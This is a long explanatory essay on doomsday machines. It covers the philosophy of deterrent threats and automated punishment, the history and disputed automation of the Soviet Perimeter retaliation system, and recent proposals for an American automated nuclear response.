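In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the machine belongs to the Soviet Union. Ellsberg reports that Kubrick took the name and the idea from Kahn, after discussing it with him. A rogue American commander sends B-52 bombers to attack without the president's authority, and a single nuclear explosion is enough to trigger the machine. The Soviet leader had installed it but hadn't yet told the world. Strangelove, the president's adviser, points out that a doomsday machine is useless if its owner keeps it secret, and the Soviet ambassador explains that the premier had planned to announce it the following Monday. (The Soviet Union later kept its real retaliation system, Perimeter, secret as well.)

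Kubrick also added a failure that better engineering would not prevent. The machine in the film has no coding error, and the explosion it detects is real, but it can't distinguish an attack ordered by a government from one ordered by a single officer. The American president telephones the Soviet premier and apologises, but neither of them can switch the machine off. Even announcing the machine in time might not have helped, since the president never wanted to attack.

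Kahn's threshold of five explosions would have saved the world in the film, but a real enemy would have known it could drop four bombs without setting off the machine.

### Is it wrong to intend it?

A doomsday machine that worked would never kill anyone. Philosophers have asked whether a threat can be wrong even so, mostly with ordinary nuclear deterrence in mind. Their problem comes from three claims, each of which seems true:

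1. Sincerely intending to retaliate may be the only reliable way to prevent a terrible wrong, and in that case it is right to form the intention.
2. If the threat fails, retaliating would kill innocent people to no purpose, so it would be wrong.
3. It is wrong to intend to do something that one knows to be wrong.

If retaliating is wrong, and intending to do wrong is wrong, then intending to retaliate is wrong. This contradicts the first claim, that the intention is right, so at least one of the three claims must be false.

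The problem comes from *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978), which describes a nation whose rival will probably attack unless the nation really intends to retaliate. Bluffing would fail because spies or leaks would expose it. The threatened retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack it is meant to prevent, or less. Yet the nation knows that, if attacked, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill many millions of civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka thought that few situations met all these conditions, because a bluff is usually worth trying, but he allowed that the nuclear standoff might.

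To support the first claim, he assumed only that one should do the most useful thing when a huge amount of harm is at stake, people will otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. This is weaker than assuming that good consequences always justify an action. Forming the intention seems to meet the three conditions because the retaliation will very likely never happen.

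The claim about intentions, which Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, has strong support too. If a man sets out to commit murder and his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think the man is as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to excuse it. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly innocent just because the neighbour never insults him again.

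Kavka answered that the principle should not apply to intentions formed to deter. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention affects other people's behaviour directly and, if it succeeds, prevents the intended act. The defender may also strongly want not to retaliate, whereas the man with the rude neighbour presumably wants to kill him.

The main reply is that a sincere intention to massacre civilians is wrong even when it is useful. The philosopher Anthony Kenny is the usual example. Dworkin, in *Nuclear Intentions*, describes him as arguing that the policy behind nuclear weapons is wrong because using them is wrong. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, thinks this is probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it, but believes there are other strong arguments against deterrence. Kavka admitted that people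 who judge morality only by character and will could easily dismiss his paradoxes, but he thought they paid too little attention to consequences.

Some of this disagreement is about risk. A government that sincerely intends to retaliate will probably do so if deterrence fails. Kavka treats that intention as creating a small chance of doing something terrible, while Kenny's side considers the readiness to do it terrible in itself.

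### Is it rational to carry it out?

David Gauthier questioned the second claim instead, in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He was writing about rationality rather than morality, and argued that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it.

The earlier invented example shows why someone might think so. Making retaliation certain cut the defender's expected loss from attacks from 0.5 to 0.12, including the loss from retaliating. The defender knew when it adopted the policy that it might suffer that loss, so an attack gives it no new reason to change its mind. MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening* describes the general view that an action that doesn't advance a person's aims can be rational if intending it advances them by influencing other people.

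The philosopher David Lewis gave the main reply in *Devil's Bargains*, siding with Kavka. He thought it could be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. Once an attack has happened, the intention has failed to prevent it, and retaliating can't change that. Lewis added that when a country's aims are morally urgent, pursuing them irrationally is itself wrong, so the puzzles about rationality and morality become the same.

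In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) revised part of his earlier position. According to MacIntosh, his later theory still supports keeping an assurance to cooperate, but no longer supports carrying out a threat to retaliate. This distinction is sensible because someone who keeps a promise after the other side has cooperated will often still be better off than if he had promised nothing. A defender who carries out a threat that failed to deter an attack gets −12, which is worse than the −10 it would have got if it had been attacked without ever threatening to retaliate.

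The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour raised a different objection. They thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if something other than the defender's later judgment guaranteed the retaliation, which in practice means some form of precommitment, such as a machine.

### Handing the act to a machine

One of Kavka's reasons for considering machines concerns the defender's own character. He argued that a defender who is both rational and good can't form the intention to retaliate, because she knows that she will have conclusive reasons not to when the time comes. If forming the intention is nevertheless right, she would first have to make herself a worse person, perhaps through a re-education programme that taught her to value revenge over innocent lives.

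Thomas Nagel had called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, since a justified act would preserve it. Kavka replied that a person can rightly start a process that later makes her less virtuous. He added that she could instead pass control of the retaliation to people who are eager to punish, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. The machine allows her to stay good, because nobody has to be willing to kill anyone after the attack.

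This seems too easy. Suppose the man with the rude neighbour fixes a gun to the gatepost and programs it to shoot the neighbour at the next insult. He no longer has to intend to pull a trigger, but he has still arranged his neighbour's death. Automation moves the decision earlier, so arming the machine is the act that needs justifying.

Kavka distinguishes two kinds of risk. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger deliberately accepts a risk of killing somebody by accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks becoming someone who kills deliberately. A person who arms a retaliation machine avoids the youth's risk, because nobody has to do any killing later. But unlike in the driver's case, the deaths would not be accidental, because she designed the machine to cause them.

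The machine also removes the chance to reconsider. Kavka observed that when someone intends a wrong and then changes his mind, we think he has corrected a moral failing. A president who sincerely intends to retaliate might still refuse when the moment comes. So if retaliation would be wrong, automating it makes that wrong more likely after an attack, and only better deterrence beforehand can make up for that.

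### Machines that punish

Two philosophers used automatic machines to ask a related question about criminals. *The Doomsday Machine* (Alexander 1980) describes a satellite that detects every crime and reads the criminal's state of mind. If the person knew the act was a crime and had no excuse, the satellite disintegrates him at once, even if the crime was deliberately overstaying at a parking space. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime.

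Most people would call that punishment excessive, as they would hanging a pickpocket. Alexander then describes a burglar with a bad heart who phones a homeowner and asks him to leave his valuables in plain sight, so that the burglar won't die searching for them. The homeowner hides them anyway, and comes home to find the burglar dead. In another example, an intruder who can't swim demands that the owner of a castle drain his moat. Few people think either owner does anything wrong by refusing.

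Alexander could find no relevant difference between these cases and the satellite. He decided that it doesn't matter that the satellite strikes after the crime, or that a less reliable one might catch only one criminal in three. (He had put some of these variations to people he knew, so the evidence for what most people think is informal.) He concluded that preventing crime is separate from giving people what they deserve. In his view, a preventive threat may be far harsher than the offence deserves if the person threatened has no right to do the act that triggers the harm and has adequate warning. A criminal who does it anyway takes a gamble that is fair, though very unwise.

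One objection is that warning someone of unjust treatment doesn't make it just. Alexander quotes the philosopher Alan Goldman, who pointed out that a society can't justify cutting off thieves' hands merely by announcing that it will. Alexander replied that Goldman had asserted, but not proved, that punishments must be proportionate even when their purpose is prevention. That reply is fair, but the moat cases don't prove the opposite, because somebody has to choose how severe the satellite will be, whereas the castle's owner only has to leave his moat alone.

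Alexander was less sure about human punishers. He asked whether an owner who comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser in his moat must call them off if he can do it with a whistle. From the owner's point of view, the trespasser's death is no longer a risk, because he decides whether it happens. But if he must call them off, people have a strong incentive to build machines that nobody can call off. Alexander said he was not prepared to settle the matter.

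Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, went on to defend human punishment as well, though of ordinary kinds such as confinement and loss of property. He started from the right to protect ourselves and derived the right to punish from the right to threaten punishment, reversing the usual order. He imagined mechanical punishers that would identify and punish wrongdoers without further human involvement. People would only switch them on, before any crime, to deter crime, much like putting up a fence. If that is permissible, Quinn argued, we may also create the threat with human police and judges, and therefore may carry it out.

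So for Quinn, the machine helps to show that the justification already existed when we made the threat. It doesn't make an otherwise wrongful punishment acceptable. By the same reasoning, if a threat was unjustified, automating it won't make it justified.

### Bystanders and mistakes

Alexander stipulates that his satellite can't harm anyone who is innocent, ignorant or excused, whereas Kahn's machine would kill mainly such people. A Russian farmer may have heard about the machine, but he hasn't attacked anybody and can't save himself by choosing not to, so he hasn't taken a gamble, fair or otherwise. Alexander remarks in a note that a true doomsday machine would destroy everyone, and that the economist James Buchanan's term "automatic enforcer" might describe the satellite more accurately.

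Quinn's argument doesn't cover the farmer either. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, explains that Quinn objected to punishing even an aggressor solely to deter other people, because that would use the aggressor as a means. Otsuka disagrees about aggressors, but the farmer isn't one, and his death would serve only to frighten his government. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, bases a right to some deterrent violence on self-defence against someone whose own wrongdoing forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed, but the farmer has forced nobody to make that choice.

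The remaining argument, from consequences, doesn't justify Kahn's machine either. Kavka's defence of the intention to retaliate requires the threatened harm to be roughly no greater than the harm it prevents. Five bombs might kill millions of people, but the machine would kill everyone, so the defence doesn't extend to it. A homicide pact machine comes closer to meeting the requirement, since it would destroy one country in response to the destruction of another.

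If the machine is triggered by mistake, there is no wrongdoer. Alexander accepts that fallibility is a reason to limit our harshest punishment, or even to question whether we should punish at all. He denies only that fallibility requires lighter punishments for lighter crimes, since courts are as likely to convict the wrong person of theft as of murder. Unlike a fine, though, disintegration can't be reversed if it was a mistake. On this view, a fallible machine that kills everybody is about as hard to justify as a punishment can be.

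No system of protection is free of mistakes, and most people accept some risk from courts, guard dogs and fences. Alexander called the question of what risks we may fairly impose on innocent people one of the hardest in social philosophy. *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment* (Cogley, 2017) defends the self-defence view of punishment against David Boonin's charge that it would justify punishing the innocent. Even if Cogley is right, someone who sets up a protective device has a reason to keep its mistakes rare and, where possible, to be able to stop them.

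The owner of Alexander's castle may perhaps let the crocodiles kill a trespasser who had fair warning. But if they have seized a lost child, he must certainly blow the whistle, and if he threw it away to frighten burglars, he is at least partly to blame for the child's death. So even an owner who would never show mercy to a guilty intruder has a moral reason to keep the whistle. He could promise to use it only for mistakes, but then burglars caught in the moat would claim to be lost.

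## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after the leadership's death

Perimeter is probably the closest any state has come to building Kahn's machine. But it would have fired ordinary missiles at an enemy instead of killing everyone on earth, and the Soviets could leave it switched off. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few retired officers and engineers, who roughly agree on how it worked but contradict one another about whether a person had to approve the launch.

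### Fourteen minutes, or six

Around the time the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers working for the Pentagon asked retired Soviet officials what they had really thought about nuclear war. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects their answers. Virtually all of these officials had believed the United States was preparing to strike first, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009).

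One of them was General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. He said satellites would spot an American launch about thirty minutes before impact, but the military waited for radar to confirm it, which left only about fourteen minutes. The order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, two minutes and 47 seconds would remain, which Korobushin thought was more than enough.

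An attack from closer by would leave no such margin. In 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* gives their flight time to Moscow as six minutes. The American government said they could not reach Moscow, but Vitalii Kataev, a defence adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, evidently didn't believe it. He told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings could only have been meant for the leaders in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles were out of their range.

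Soviet precautions against unauthorised launches made a decapitation strike more dangerous. Podvig (2025) writes that early Soviet nuclear weapons had no blocking devices, and that units checked the codes in an order against codes the General Staff had given them in advance. By the 1980s, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), lower commanders could not fire without unlock codes held by the General Staff. This prevented a rogue officer from starting a war, but it also meant that an attacker who destroyed the General Staff might leave the surviving missiles locked.

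The officials disagreed about what their leaders had planned to do. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer with over thirty years' experience, said the leaders intended to strike first if they saw an attack coming, because those who understood the equipment doubted it could survive an attack and respond. Korobushin insisted that the leaders planned to fire only while the American missiles were in the air. Either plan would fail if the leaders died before deciding. Work on Perimeter began in 1974 to deal with that possibility.

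### From the switch to the silos

The American journalist David Hoffman wrote the best-known history of the system, *The Dead Hand* (2009). Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes him as saying that a "higher authority" who feared a nuclear attack would arm Perimeter by giving a "permission sanction". In Blair's account, this message includes part of the unlock codes, so without it the crew in the bunker would have lacked both the permission and the means to launch.

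An interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off. He answered that the system was switched off and that the military would activate it only during a crisis. But Kataev said in the same interview that his department had considered the whole of the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and had kept somebody on duty every night. Leaders who thought this way might have left the system on for a long time, which makes Korobushin's answer less reassuring.

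Once armed, Perimeter would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and a sudden rise in air pressure; Surikov listed light, radiation and ground tremors. Combining several sensors helps prevent false triggers, since an earthquake shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation. The system also did not use reports of approaching missiles, so a faulty warning satellite could not have triggered it directly. But, as with the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, its sensors could not show who had ordered an explosion, or whether anybody had.

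The system would also check its lines to the General Staff. According to Thompson's account, which relies heavily on Yarynich, if the lines were open and somewhere between fifteen minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, Perimeter would shut down, on the assumption that people with authority to retaliate were still alive. Losing contact could lead to retaliation only if nuclear weapons had also gone off. This was a sensible precaution, because military communications fail fairly often for ordinary reasons.

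If the lines were dead, authority passed to officers in a hardened underground bunker. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) says there were three officers. Hoffman describes the bunkers as concrete globes, which the Soviets called *shariki*, or little balls. Beudot puts the bunker in the Ural Mountains, whereas Blair describes a radio bunker south of Moscow. They may be describing different parts of the system or different periods.

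The officers would then launch the command rockets, long-range missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. Korobushin said that their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum for ordinary missile silos. This makes sense, because the other missiles would be useless unless a few command rockets survived. Each rocket would fly over the missile fields for about thirty minutes, broadcasting the order to fire and its codes. Beudot cites a count of 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, carrying more than 6,400 warheads, though only those that survived the attack could respond.

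### The crews who no longer had to be asked

The missiles would launch automatically when they received the signal. Blair reports that even missiles on trucks would do this, and that local crews would take no part. Perimeter therefore kept one human decision after the attack but removed many others.

Beudot, drawing on Hoffman's book, notes that many Soviet officers who received a launch order in an exercise tried to call headquarters back to confirm it. The military once put its forces on high alert by accident, and all but one of the officers either did nothing or telephoned to check. Beudot treats this as confusion that Perimeter would sensibly avoid. But if the order had been a mistake, those calls would probably have exposed it. Each crew that had to turn its own keys could have vetoed a launch, and the command rockets removed that check by bypassing the crews.

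The three officers in the globe could not telephone anybody either, since they would have authority to launch only if the lines to Moscow were dead. Hoffman thought that a well-drilled crew would naturally launch. Yarynich, more hopeful, saw the crew as a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might ask what the point of firing would be when half the world was already destroyed. Nobody can test which of them was right, because officers in an exercise know, or strongly suspect, that the missiles will stay in the ground.

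The system therefore gave a few people a veto, since leaders could decline to arm it and the bunker crew could decline to launch.

### Did anyone build the automatic version?

People often use "Dead Hand" and "Perimeter" interchangeably, but it is clearer to reserve "Dead Hand" for a fully automatic version, in which the sensors would launch the command rockets without a crew. Soviet engineers designed such a trigger, but the witnesses disagree about whether the military ever installed it.

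| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | In place, and nobody needs to push a button, but switched on only in a crisis |
| Kataev | Former Central Committee defence adviser | Working by the early 1980s, once somebody had activated it in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich | General who advised the General Staff on doctrine | Considered, then dropped as too dangerous and unreliable |
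| Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | Designed by him and his staff, then rejected |
| Yarynich | Former officer who helped build Perimeter | A crew makes the final decision |

Surikov gave the most detailed account of a decision against the automatic system. In September 1993 he told Hines and colleagues that he had presented the design to the head of his institute and to the Central Committee secretary in charge of the arms industry. Both approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and the mechanism "was never realized". Nine months before Surikov gave this account, Korobushin had told the researchers that the automatic system existed.

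The two men's accounts seem incompatible unless they were describing different things. Surikov seems more believable on this point, because an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. Korobushin may have exaggerated, since he was telling an American that American war plans "would have been futile". He may also have meant only that nobody at the missile bases would need to push a button, which agrees with the other accounts. The researchers wrote up both interviews from notes, so a single phrase is weak evidence.

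Kataev's support for Korobushin is also weaker than it looks. Hines and colleagues tried to question people separately, because they worried about intimidation and about colleagues adjusting their stories to agree, but they interviewed Korobushin in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in. Kataev did confirm the system separately, and Rijmenants (2010) takes from his interview that the Dead Hand was one of two triggers for the same command rockets. This may explain part of the confusion. If the rockets could be started either manually or automatically, the Soviet military could have built nearly everything the witnesses describe except the automatic trigger.

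The interviews have not settled the question for later writers. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, takes them as evidence that the system might never have been fully deployed, but also that it might have been fully automatic. Hoffman has said that the Soviets drew up plans for a machine that needed no human action and decided the idea was crazy.

Blair changed his emphasis too. In a 1993 New York Times article, he called everything except the crew's mechanical tasks "totally automated". A few months later Yarynich published a reply in the same newspaper under the headline "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". By 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic", according to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum. He had placed people in the bunker from the start, so his account changed only on whether their job included deciding.

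The Soviet Union probably fielded the version with a crew and rejected the automatic one. Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich had all worked on the system or on the doctrine behind it, and their accounts are consistent with each other. But these accounts are recollections, and no order by Akhromeev has been found that would confirm them.

### Two missiles on 13 November 1984

The best physical evidence for Perimeter is a test that American intelligence observed but did not at first find unusual. On 13 November 1984 the Soviet Union fired two long-range missiles forty minutes apart. Blair later pieced together the connection by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system and American officials who confirmed important details.

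The General Staff began the exercise from a mock war room in Leningrad. It sent the arming message to a radio station in the Moscow military district, and the station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of a group of heavy SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. One missile left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

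The test shows that a command rocket in flight could launch a missile hundreds of miles away. It is much weaker evidence of what made the radio station send the order, so it doesn't help much in choosing between Korobushin's account and Surikov's. Nobody had set off a nuclear weapon near Moscow, so somebody must have simulated the explosions or skipped that step. An American analyst tracking the two missiles could not have known whether an officer in the bunker had pressed a button.

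Sources also differ on when the system entered service. The usual date is January 1985, which Beudot's account supports. Korobushin said that the Soviets "developed" a system that could order missile launches in 1977, and Kataev said the Dead Hand was definitely working by the early 1980s. The command rocket flew seven times between 1979 and 1986, succeeding fully six times and partially once, so testing continued after the system officially entered service. Korobushin may have meant the design, and Kataev an early set of rockets. January 1985 is probably the best date for the complete system.

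If so, Akhromeev rejected the automatic trigger very late. Hines and colleagues infer that he did so as chief of the General Staff, a post he took up on 6 September 1984, about two months before the test. Surikov's trigger may have been a proposed addition to an almost finished system, or the inference may be wrong and Akhromeev decided earlier, in a more junior job.

### Whom does a secret deter?

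The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, so Strangelove's objection to a secret doomsday machine applies to it. Blair published the first details in October 1993, when the system had been in service for more than eight years and the Soviet Union had already dissolved.

A few Americans may have known earlier, but the knowledge had not spread far. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that James Woolsey, who was director of the CIA when Blair's article appeared, replied "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" when Thompson told him about the system years later.

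Thompson found several reasons for the silence. The Soviet government was secretive about nearly everything military, and it feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew about it. The reason that interested him most, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), was that the Soviets "also built the system to deter themselves."

The argument for Perimeter is that a leader who received a warning of attack would start a nuclear war if he fired and the warning was false, but might die before he could retaliate if he waited and it was true. The Citizen's *Dead Hand’s nuclear revenge* reports Yarynich's view that the leader could instead switch on Perimeter and wait, confident that even his own death would not prevent retaliation. Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of the people Thompson interviewed, thought the system was meant to calm the hotheads, because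 revenge would come whatever happened.

Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose the leader thinks that firing on a false warning would cost 100, and that failing to retaliate for a real attack would cost 50. (Unlike the cool-headed defender in the earlier game, he cares about retaliation even when it is too late to deter anyone.) Let p be his estimate of the chance that the warning is real. Without Perimeter, and assuming that waiting means losing the chance to retaliate, he fires if

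50p > 100(1 − p), or in other words p > 2/3.

If he has Perimeter and believes it would work nine times out of ten, his expected loss from waiting through a real attack falls to a tenth of what it was. He then fires only if 5p > 100(1 − p), so he must be more than 95% sure the attack is real. If he believes the system would work only half the time, he fires when he is more than 80% sure.

This effect doesn't depend on the enemy knowing about the system, so it fits the system's secrecy. But the leader has to trust the machine, and Smith notes doubts in the interviews about its reliability. The leader also needs time to arm it. If a missile from West Germany really could have reached Moscow in six minutes, he might have had barely enough time.

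The argument also depends on the leader being tempted to fire, and not all Soviet leaders seem to have been. Burr and Savranskaya recount a 1972 exercise in which officers told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that an American attack would kill 80 million of his citizens, then asked him to push a button. He trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Four years later a massive stroke left Brezhnev almost inactive.

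Perimeter may have restrained leaders who were quick to launch, but it might have made retaliation more likely under a reluctant one like Brezhnev. Instead of ordering the deaths of millions himself, he could approve a system that might pass the decision to three officers he had never met. Hoffman describes this as a way for an ailing leader to say that he was delegating the decision to somebody else. Because arming the system feels much less final than firing missiles, a frightened leader might also do it on weaker evidence.

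The simpler explanation for Perimeter is that it secured the second strike, and much of the older evidence supports it. Burr and Savranskaya report that as Soviet political leaders came to understand the danger of nuclear war, they demanded that retaliation be a real option, which meant stronger silos, better warning and better command systems, including command missiles. Korobushin brought up the automatic system when asked about Presidential Directive 59, an American policy of 1980. Press reports at the time suggested that the policy involved attacking the Soviet leadership early in a war. His answer was that killing the leaders would not have helped. (Work on Perimeter had begun six years before the directive, so it can't have been the original reason.)

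Korobushin also said that all his service's planning assumed it would fire before the American missiles landed. If the high command had wanted Perimeter mainly so that leaders could safely wait, its plans would probably have relied on waiting. The evidence that Perimeter was meant to encourage restraint comes largely from what a few people said long afterwards, when that was the more attractive purpose for it to have had.

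But guaranteeing retaliation and giving leaders time to wait are compatible purposes, because a leader can risk waiting only if he believes that retaliation will follow even if he is killed. So Perimeter was probably built to guarantee retaliation, and some of its builders understood that it might also give leaders more time. It is unknown whether it ever did, since there is no confirmed case of a leader arming it on a real warning. The best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, came more than a year before the system officially entered service.

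Securing the second strike doesn't fully explain the secrecy, though. Perhaps Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans already expected retaliation, and saw Perimeter as a way to ensure it would happen. That would be reasonable as long as the Americans did expect it. But if someone in Washington had become convinced that a quick strike on Moscow would paralyse the Soviet arsenal, Moscow was hiding the fact most likely to change his mind, which was that Perimeter existed.

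### American rockets with a recorded message

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System was in service from the 1960s until 1991. For most of that time it consisted of a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If ordinary communications failed, a crew would record a short coded order and launch one of the missiles, which would broadcast the recording over a wide area as it flew.

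Korobushin may have had this system partly in mind when he told Hines and colleagues about American flying command centres that would use the president's recorded voice to order a launch. He said the Soviets had then developed something "similar but better".

Perimeter was certainly more automatic than the American system, which had no sensors to detect an attack and no way to determine whether the leadership was dead. An American officer with the necessary authority had to give the order. The Soviet rockets sent their order directly to the missiles, while the American broadcast went to bomber, missile and submarine crews, who would check the code and carry out the launch themselves, so any of them could still refuse.

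The Americans relied mostly on delegated launch authority to guard against a strike that killed their leaders. Blair called this their version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority." He pointed out that it applied under much the same conditions as Perimeter, when contact with the national leadership was lost and there were signs of nuclear explosions on home soil. The triggers are comparable, but a general who has lost contact with Washington can look at other evidence, wait another hour, or decide that something about the situation makes no sense. The Soviet bunker crew could do some of this too, if Yarynich was right about them.

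A command rocket therefore doesn't require removing the human veto. The rocket is a missile carrying a radio, and it can transmit an order from a president or from a set of sensors. Two governments with similar hardware and similar fears chose to put people at different points in the launch process.

### What Russia has said since

Russian officers have said several times that Perimeter still exists. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that it was in operation. His is the strongest public statement because he commanded the missiles that the system would launch. However, the claim rests on his word, and he had an obvious interest in the world believing it.

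In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the service, said that Perimeter was functioning and had even been improved. Warrior Maven notes that it isn't clear what he meant by either word. An improvement could be newer rockets, better sensors or a different role for the crew, and a change in the crew's role would matter far more than the other two.

Yesin also worried that the system might become ineffective after the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned the Pershing II and similar land-based missiles. He was presumably thinking again of their short flight times. Perimeter was meant to survive a sudden attack on Moscow, but leaders there have to switch it on beforehand, so an attack that arrives before they do would defeat it. Russia could prevent this by keeping the system armed all the time, but that would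 increase the risk of a false trigger.

Russia's leaders still normally decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes a control centre for the strategic nuclear forces that manages the use of nuclear weapons as the country's highest political and military leaders decide. Perimeter would matter only if both the centre and those leaders were gone.

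In the summer of 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, used the system as a public threat when he mentioned the "Dead Hand" on social media during an argument with Donald Trump. On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. He didn't say whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered.

Both statements are on record, but neither shows what condition the system is in. Medvedev gave no technical details and no longer held the office with the authority to order its use. He still got a public response from an American president by mentioning the system's nickname, without having to prove that it worked. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had kept the system secret and gained little deterrence from it abroad.

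## Proposals for new automatic retaliation systems

In an August 2019 article in War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need a dead hand of its own. Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, also carries the article. Lowther and McGiffin expected readers to compare the idea to *Dr. Strangelove*, and some did. In a 2024 sequel, also in War on the Rocks, they argued that the need had grown because China was expanding its arsenal, Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine, and North Korea was building more missiles.

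### Less time to decide

Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the time to about 30 minutes, and missiles fired from submarines to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin think newer Russian and Chinese weapons will cut it further. An engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes, so radar may miss them. A Russian company also sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. An enemy could use such weapons to wreck the American command system before anyone ordered a response.

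Presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, according to the 2024 article, so a president would face the decision for the first time while hurrying to a bunker or an aircraft. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that sceptics expect a machine to be perfect but accept people who make mistakes under stress and defer to the group. If he is right, a president would probably choose better in peacetime, with advisers in the room.

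Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could put missiles on trucks and trains so that more of them survived an attack, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first whenever intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which seems less cautious than an automatic system that waits for an actual launch. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that its adversaries had as little time to respond as it did and a reason to negotiate, though this would fail if even one of them refused.

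They did not claim that the technology was ready. In 2019 they wrote that artificial intelligence had had many failures, and that no program could learn nuclear war by repetition, as one had learned the board game Go. They said they cared less about which option the country chose than about its failure to deal with the shrinking time to respond to an attack.

### What the president would still decide

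The 2024 design relies on responses that the president has chosen in peacetime. In manual mode, the system processes warning data faster and shows the president the chosen response that best fits the attack, and the president then decides. In automatic mode, the system matches the attack to the closest scenario and authorises the response itself. The president would tell the adversary when switching to automatic mode in a crisis, which avoids the mistake of keeping the system secret.

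A person still arms the system but approves its responses in advance, and an unforeseen attack would trigger the response meant for the most similar attack in the plans.

Lowther and McGiffin don't say whether the president could return the system to manual control once it had detected missiles, whether there would be a pause before launch, or who could abort the launch if the president died after switching the system to automatic. They don't propose bypassing the missile crews the way Perimeter's command rockets did, so the crews might keep a veto, though they would have little reason to refuse an order that looked exactly like one from the president.

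If the president can cancel an automatic response, an attacker might launch deliberately and then telephone to claim it was an accident. Removing the power to cancel would leave the president unable to stop retaliation even when the launch really was an accident.

The proposed system would also act on weaker evidence than Perimeter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out in 2019 that the Soviet system needed signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of communication with Moscow, whereas the American one could respond to missiles still in flight. Lowther and McGiffin present this as progress, because the system would assess the threat instead of only detecting that it had lost contact with its commanders. It also means that an error alone in the warning system could start a war.

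### Whether submarines are enough

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons change very little. The Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, might destroy a port but can't reach the air base in Nebraska from which the military commands its nuclear forces. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast threaten Washington, but they did during the Cold War too. O'Brien thought Russia wanted these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as President Putin had said publicly.

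Even a successful surprise attack would leave American missile submarines at sea. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told the Bulletin that a country sure of its second strike can accept a somewhat slower response. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. That is true, but the automatic system they propose wouldn't stop the incoming missiles either. It would fire American missiles before they could be destroyed on the ground, so it would protect Americans only if it deterred the attack.

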